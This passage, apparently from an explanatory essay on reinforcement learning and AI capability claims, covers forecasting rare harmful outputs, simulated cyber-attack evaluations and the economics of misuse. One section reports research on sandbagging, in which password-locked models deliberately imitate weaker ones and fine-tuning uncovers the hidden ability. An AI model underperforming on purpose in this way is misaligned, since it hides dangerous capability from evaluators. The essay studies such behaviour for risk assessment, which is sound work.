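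Calling the change an amplification of steps is informative only if the base model took those steps often enough to earn rewards. Otherwise the description would fit any change, because a softmax model gives every token some probability. The other program described earlier depends on a single token with a probability of one in a million. Splitting it into smaller steps would not reveal any that the base model already took regularly.

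In any softmax model, reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model can produce. Some researchers also infer from this amplification reading that the trained model cannot go beyond what the base model reaches in practice. That conclusion does not follow without the further assumption that training can amplify only complete solutions that the base model itself would sample.

That assumption is false when learning carries over between problems. After each update, training samples from the changed model, which may now solve problems that the base model almost never solved. In the staged example, a group of eight attempts would usually include a success at both stages, and every update would be a reweighting. The base model would need about 2.3 million attempts to match the result by sampling whole programs. A search that checked every choice would need only about 40 tries, but it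 would require a checker for each step, while training needed only a check of the final result.

Kim and colleagues' experiments also suggest that repeated updates can achieve more than reweighting the base model's answers once. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6 to 63.4 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 74.8 percent. Fine-tuning the base model on answers from the reinforcement-trained model raised it to 74.2 percent. Kim and colleagues conclude that the base model's output distribution did not contain these better answers, but the answers may only have been rare. The fine-tuning on the base model's own answers also used at most eight correct answers per question, so a larger set might have narrowed the gap.

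Some tasks can still limit what a model learns through training. Nobody can teach a model to guess a random 128-bit key by starting with shorter keys, because knowing one key reveals nothing about another. If a test shows only whether the whole key is right, the model has no partial success to build on, and the coverage bound applies. If the test showed whether each bit was right, the model could find the key in about two tries per bit.

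Mathematics and programming problems lie between these cases, and how much carries over depends on both the training problems and the base model. The losses Yue and colleagues measured show that existing training runs often fail to extend what a model can solve with many attempts, but they do not establish that reweighting made the failure inevitable. In Qu's experiment, 100 worked combinations were enough to raise Qwen3-1.7B's success rate after reinforcement learning from zero to 45 percent, with the same algorithm and reward.

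## Which notion claims about capability and risk depend on

Qu's Qwen3-1.7B could not combine the two operations before it had seen any worked combinations, but it learned to do so after a few examples and some reinforcement learning. Arguments about reinforcement learning often confuse a model's current performance with its response to training, and confuse both with where a skill came from.

### Performance, origin and trainability

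A claim about performance describes what a model does now. It needs a success rate and the prompt, tools, number of attempts and amount of computation that produced it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave a well-specified example in May 2026. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to those in AISI's collection.

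A claim about origin concerns which stage of training produced a skill, and a claim about trainability concerns what further training would produce. Each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The model passes the tests in nine attempts out of ten | Success rate with a stated prompt, tools and budget |
| Origin | Reinforcement learning taught the model to write this program | Success rates before and after training, under settings that suit each model, and a record of what the training supplied |
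| Trainability | More training would let the model solve harder problems | Training runs with a stated budget, the share of attempts that earn a reward, and results on problems outside the training set |

Evidence for one of these claims can be almost useless for another. A finding that reinforcement learning only amplified what a base model could already do is about where the capability came from. It does not by itself establish a limit on what more training could achieve, and it is not evidence about how dangerous the model is now. If the program in the running example were an attack on a hospital's network, the hospital would be in just as much danger even if pretraining had supplied most of the skill.

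Which training stage a skill came from matters to someone deciding which model to release. If pretraining supplied most of a dangerous skill and a short run of reinforcement learning made it reliable, withholding only the final model offers little protection, because others could repeat the short run on the base model. If the last stage needed rare data or a lot of computation, withholding the final model would protect more.

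### What happens after a failed attempt

How dangerous a small success probability is depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can try thousands of attacks without anyone noticing, and a working attack is easy to recognize. For that person, training mainly reduces the number of attempts needed to succeed, and the matching budget measures this reduction. By contrast, a failed attack on a live network may alert the defenders.

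Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack, for instance because defenders notice it and lock the attacker out. The attacker continues until an attempt succeeds or a failure ends the attack. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back at the start. The overall chance of success, w, therefore satisfies w = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)w, which gives

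w = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success probability per attempt | w when d = 0.0001 | w when d = 0.01 | w when d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | above 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

If failures never end the attack, w is 1 for any p above zero, given enough time and money. Otherwise, the attacker is more likely than not to succeed only if the odds of success on each attempt exceed d. If d is 0.01, training that raises p from one in a million to 0.9 takes an attack from almost hopeless to almost certain to succeed. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 makes little difference, because an attacker with a 30 percent chance per attempt will usually succeed before anyone notices.

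The formula assumes that defenders notice every failure with the same probability and learn nothing from the ones they miss. It also covers only one target. An attacker who gets one try at each of 1,000 companies, with a 1 percent chance of success each time, would still expect to break into ten of them.

Rehearsal can also make a one-shot attack repeatable. If the attacker can build a private copy of the target, a model can try methods on the copy until one works, and the attacker can then use that method on the real target. The attack may still fail if the copy differs from the target. Rehearsal is hardest when an attack can be tested only by carrying it out, or when each test takes weeks and expensive materials.

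In other cases, the failures do the harm. An AI agent with permission to change a hospital's medication records can injure a patient with one wrong entry. Raising its success rate from one in a million to nine in ten makes each use safer, but it may also lead the hospital to use an agent it would otherwise have rejected. The agent would then make about 100 mistakes in its first 1,000 changes. Even with a 99.9 percent success rate, it would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million changes.

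### Rare events at scale

A behavior with a probability of 10^−7 per use would occur about 100 times in a billion uses. A tester who made 10,000 attempts would have a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 30 million attempts without an occurrence to show that the rate was below 10^−7.

That rate is an average over many prompts, and the danger depends on how the probability is spread among them. If every prompt has a 10^−7 chance of producing a harmful answer, nobody can make one more likely by choosing a particular prompt. If one prompt in a million has a 10 percent chance and the rest have none, the average is the same, but anyone who finds one of those prompts can get the answer within a few dozen attempts. Developers could remove the second risk by blocking the few dangerous prompts, but blocking prompts would not remove the first.

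Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this spread to predict failures that were too rare to appear in testing. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior of interest. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one occurrence is

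1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk often comes from the prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, it follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−s)

They estimate C and s from the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose Q is 10^−9 for 100 prompts and 10^−6 for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is then 10^−4 for 10,000 prompts, about 0.002 for 100,000 and about 0.02 for a million. A model could therefore look safe in a test of 1,000 prompts, where the worst prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and still fail about one time in 50 on a prompt from one of a million users.

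The group tested the method on requests, written by another model, for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sizes they tried, the average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The new method also underestimated the danger less often than the simpler one, 34 percent of the time rather than 72 percent.

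Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and looked for telltale words instead. They correctly forecast whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts 75 percent of the time.

These experiments used at most hundreds of thousands of prompts, whereas public services handle billions. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but attackers change their prompts when one fails. The forecasts therefore fit accidental failures and casual misuse better than determined attacks.

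### Arguments that a model cannot do harm

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it failed at dangerous tasks in testing. Ten failures in ten trials are weak support for this, since the success rate per attempt, p, could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts.

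AISI's tests show how quickly a finding that models cannot do a task can become outdated. The institute built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model had completed it before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in.

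| Month in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
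| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The count of 12 comes from Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, which also reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

Ten runs give only a rough success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval is 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10, and 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur 37 percent of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to complete, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

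Partial progress can reveal more than a count of complete solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but it got through 16 of the 32 steps on average. A model with that average that was equally likely to get stuck at every step would complete the whole attack about 22 percent of the time, and ten runs would all fall short 9 percent of the time. Some steps are probably harder than others, so the true completion rate may have been much lower. Still, when a model gets halfway on average, its failure to finish is weak evidence that it can't carry out the attack.

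For an attacker who can retry freely, 3 successes in 10 and 6 in 10 are not very different. If those were the true rates, the attacker would need seven attempts at the lower rate and three at the higher rate for a 90 percent chance of success. If the first failure ended the attack, the newer version would be twice as dangerous. AISI did not measure how often a failure would end an attack (d), because The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. The results are therefore evidence about the success rate per attempt (p) but provide little evidence about d.

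This helps reconcile two official descriptions of the December results. AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More computation, better software around the model or a human guide could all raise a model's success rate on the test. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A score can be a minimum for what a model could do in the simulation and still exceed what it could do against a defended company. A router error in the simulation also gave the models an unintended advantage by letting them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

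Evaluators should count repeated attempts in a way that matches the threat. AISI reports average success rates over several runs for its tests of individual hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* instead counts challenges that the model solved at least once, including 7 of 11 long attack scenarios and 19 of 197 challenges involving real systems. A model that solved every challenge one time in five would score 20 percent on average, but over five attempts it would solve 67 percent of the challenges at least once. The average better describes an attacker who has only one attempt, while the higher figure better describes one who can retry and recognize success.

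### Looking for hidden abilities

A low score can also mean that testers failed to bring out what a model can do. Elicitation is the search for the prompt, tools or training that produces a model's best performance. Refusals are the simplest obstacle. When NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated Kimi K3, it compared the model with American models whose safeguards had been switched off by evaluators, so that refusals would not hide their abilities. AISI did the same in its December tests.

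Limits on computation are another obstacle. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and says the cap understates what they can do. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. Although scores under a tight cap can show a trend, they don't establish that a model is unable to do harm when an attacker can easily buy more tokens.

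A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied how well testers could uncover hidden abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so unlike testers of ordinary models, they knew the ability was there. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

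Fine-tuning got around the lock, but guessing at passwords and trying simple tricks did not. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and no demonstrations, was less dependable. In programming, it recovered most of the performance when the weaker model that the locked one imitated was fairly competent. It did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model almost never found a good solution, and it recovered nothing when the locked model had learned to produce random tokens. Ordinary training can also fail because there are too few successes to reward, but here the model certainly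 had the ability. A failed attempt to train a skill into a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that by 2024 major developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had said they planned to use fine-tuning in tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. Fine-tuning a locked model on solutions from the weaker Llama 7B often left it far below its hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

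Naturally hidden abilities could be harder to uncover. The group had trained the locked models to perform well with the password, so good answers were probably unusually easy to elicit. In a small experiment with models that had learned the lock from the start of their training, unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations. That was still not many, but the models were tiny and the task was artificial.

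### What further training can reach

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and possesses one if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, for example, but can't supply the ability itself, as a French–English dictionary would. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out abilities that easy fine-tuning could add, which matter if the person doing the fine-tuning has the weights.

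A broader measure is reachability, which Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, define relative to a training budget B and a set of permitted training methods. A model's reachability is the highest average performance that any of those methods can produce within the budget:

Reach_B(model) = the maximum, over permitted methods, of the expected score after training

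The group measured this on public checkpoints (saved stages of training) of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5 percent of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent, and the best run from the other reached 55 percent. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored only 2.5 percent, yet 500 training steps raised its score by 79.5 percentage points on average. Anyone who argued from inability based on any of these low scores would have missed how differently the checkpoints responded to training.

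Mao and colleagues also replaced the correct rewards with coin flips. A random reward gives no information about which answers are right, so any average improvement must come from the model, the prompts or the training process. With random rewards, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained only 4.3 points. A slightly later checkpoint, taken after the model had begun training on more carefully selected data, gained an average of 26.8 points from a starting score of 13.5 percent.

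These gains were unstable and came mainly from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Across twelve checkpoints late in training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. The best runs' scores also overstate what someone could achieve without knowing any answers, because identifying the best run requires a test with correct answers. The average is more relevant to a claim about cheap, reliable training.

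In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later checkpoint on identical written answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Because each pair of runs used the same texts and rewards, the difference in learning must have come from the models themselves. Sampling a model's outputs, however many times, may therefore not be enough to predict how it will respond to training.

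Mao and colleagues suggest that a model may only become more reliable at producing answers it could already find. This would matter for a claim about where the capability came from, but it would not make the trained model less dangerous if the task were harmful.

### The cheapest route to reliable success

Someone who wants a model to do something dangerous can sample many times, search for a better prompt or fine-tune the model. Each route has a fixed cost F and a cost c for each success. To obtain N successes, the person would choose the route with the lowest total:

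F + N × c

Suppose each attempt costs one cent and the model succeeds once in a million attempts, as in the running example. A $5,000 search for a better prompt would raise the success rate to 1 percent, and $20,000 of fine-tuning would raise it to 90 percent. With these invented figures, the totals are:

| Successes needed | Sampling | Better prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $5,001 | $20,000 |
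| 100 | $1 million | $5,100 | $20,001 |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | $105,000 | $21,111 |

A better prompt is the cheapest route until the person needs about 15,000 successes. These totals assume that failures do no harm and that successes are easy to recognize. If the first failure would end the attack, the better prompt would be almost useless, and the relevant figure would be the $20,000 cost of a reliable model. The base model's success rate alone does not indicate that cost.

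The price also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, limit fine-tuning and close the account of someone who sends thousands of similar prompts. Closing the account has the same effect as detection in the earlier formula, since it penalizes failed attempts. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can sample and fine-tune it without these restrictions. One person can also pay the fixed cost of training and share the result, so that everyone else pays only for the attempts. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-funded person willing to share, which may be far larger than the typical attacker's.

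Released models can also make each attempt much cheaper. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI's costs for a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network were about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have released weights. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. If each had a 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88 percent.

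On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, and the best released models were about seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI had not tuned its tests for the released models, so those models may be slightly better than their scores. AISI warns that the size of the gap does not predict whether released models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Could such a claim ever be wrong?

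A critic can object that counting every reachable behavior as a capability makes claims about risk impossible to refute. Every expert model began as a network with random weights, so enough training can produce any skill that any model has. If a skill counts as a capability whenever some prompt or training run would bring it out, every large network has every capability, and calling one network dangerous does not distinguish it from the others. Failing to bring out a dangerous skill in a test could not count against the claim, because its defender could always say the testers should have tried harder.

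Jones and colleagues raise the related problem that testers who optimize a prompt or fine-tune a model to produce some behavior may find one too rare to occur in practice. They may also miss a real danger by optimizing the wrong thing. For accidental failures in ordinary use, how often they occur is a better guide than the best result a determined tester can force.

The objection succeeds against reachability without limits, but it is much weaker against the version that Mao and colleagues define, which fixes the budget and methods in advance. For example, one such claim might be that someone with $20,000, public data and no expert solutions could train a given model to complete an attack in at least half of its attempts. If a skilled team spends the money and fails, this is evidence against the claim. It is not proof, because another team might have found a better method, but most claims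 about what people can do with a technology have this weakness.

The claim should also compare the new model with models that are already public. If the same $20,000 would produce the same result from one of those, releasing the new model adds little danger, however easy it is to train. The added danger depends on how much the release lowers the price of getting that result. Releasing the random network also adds little danger by this comparison, since training it to the level of an expert would cost far more than starting from any existing language model.

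The critic has a stronger point about released weights. A company that hosts a model can repeat its tests when better training methods appear and restrict the model if the results change, but a developer that releases the weights cannot withdraw them. A claim that nobody can cheaply make the released model dangerous therefore has to cover methods not yet invented. No test before release can settle that, so the claim becomes a forecast of how fast the cost of making the model dangerous will fall.
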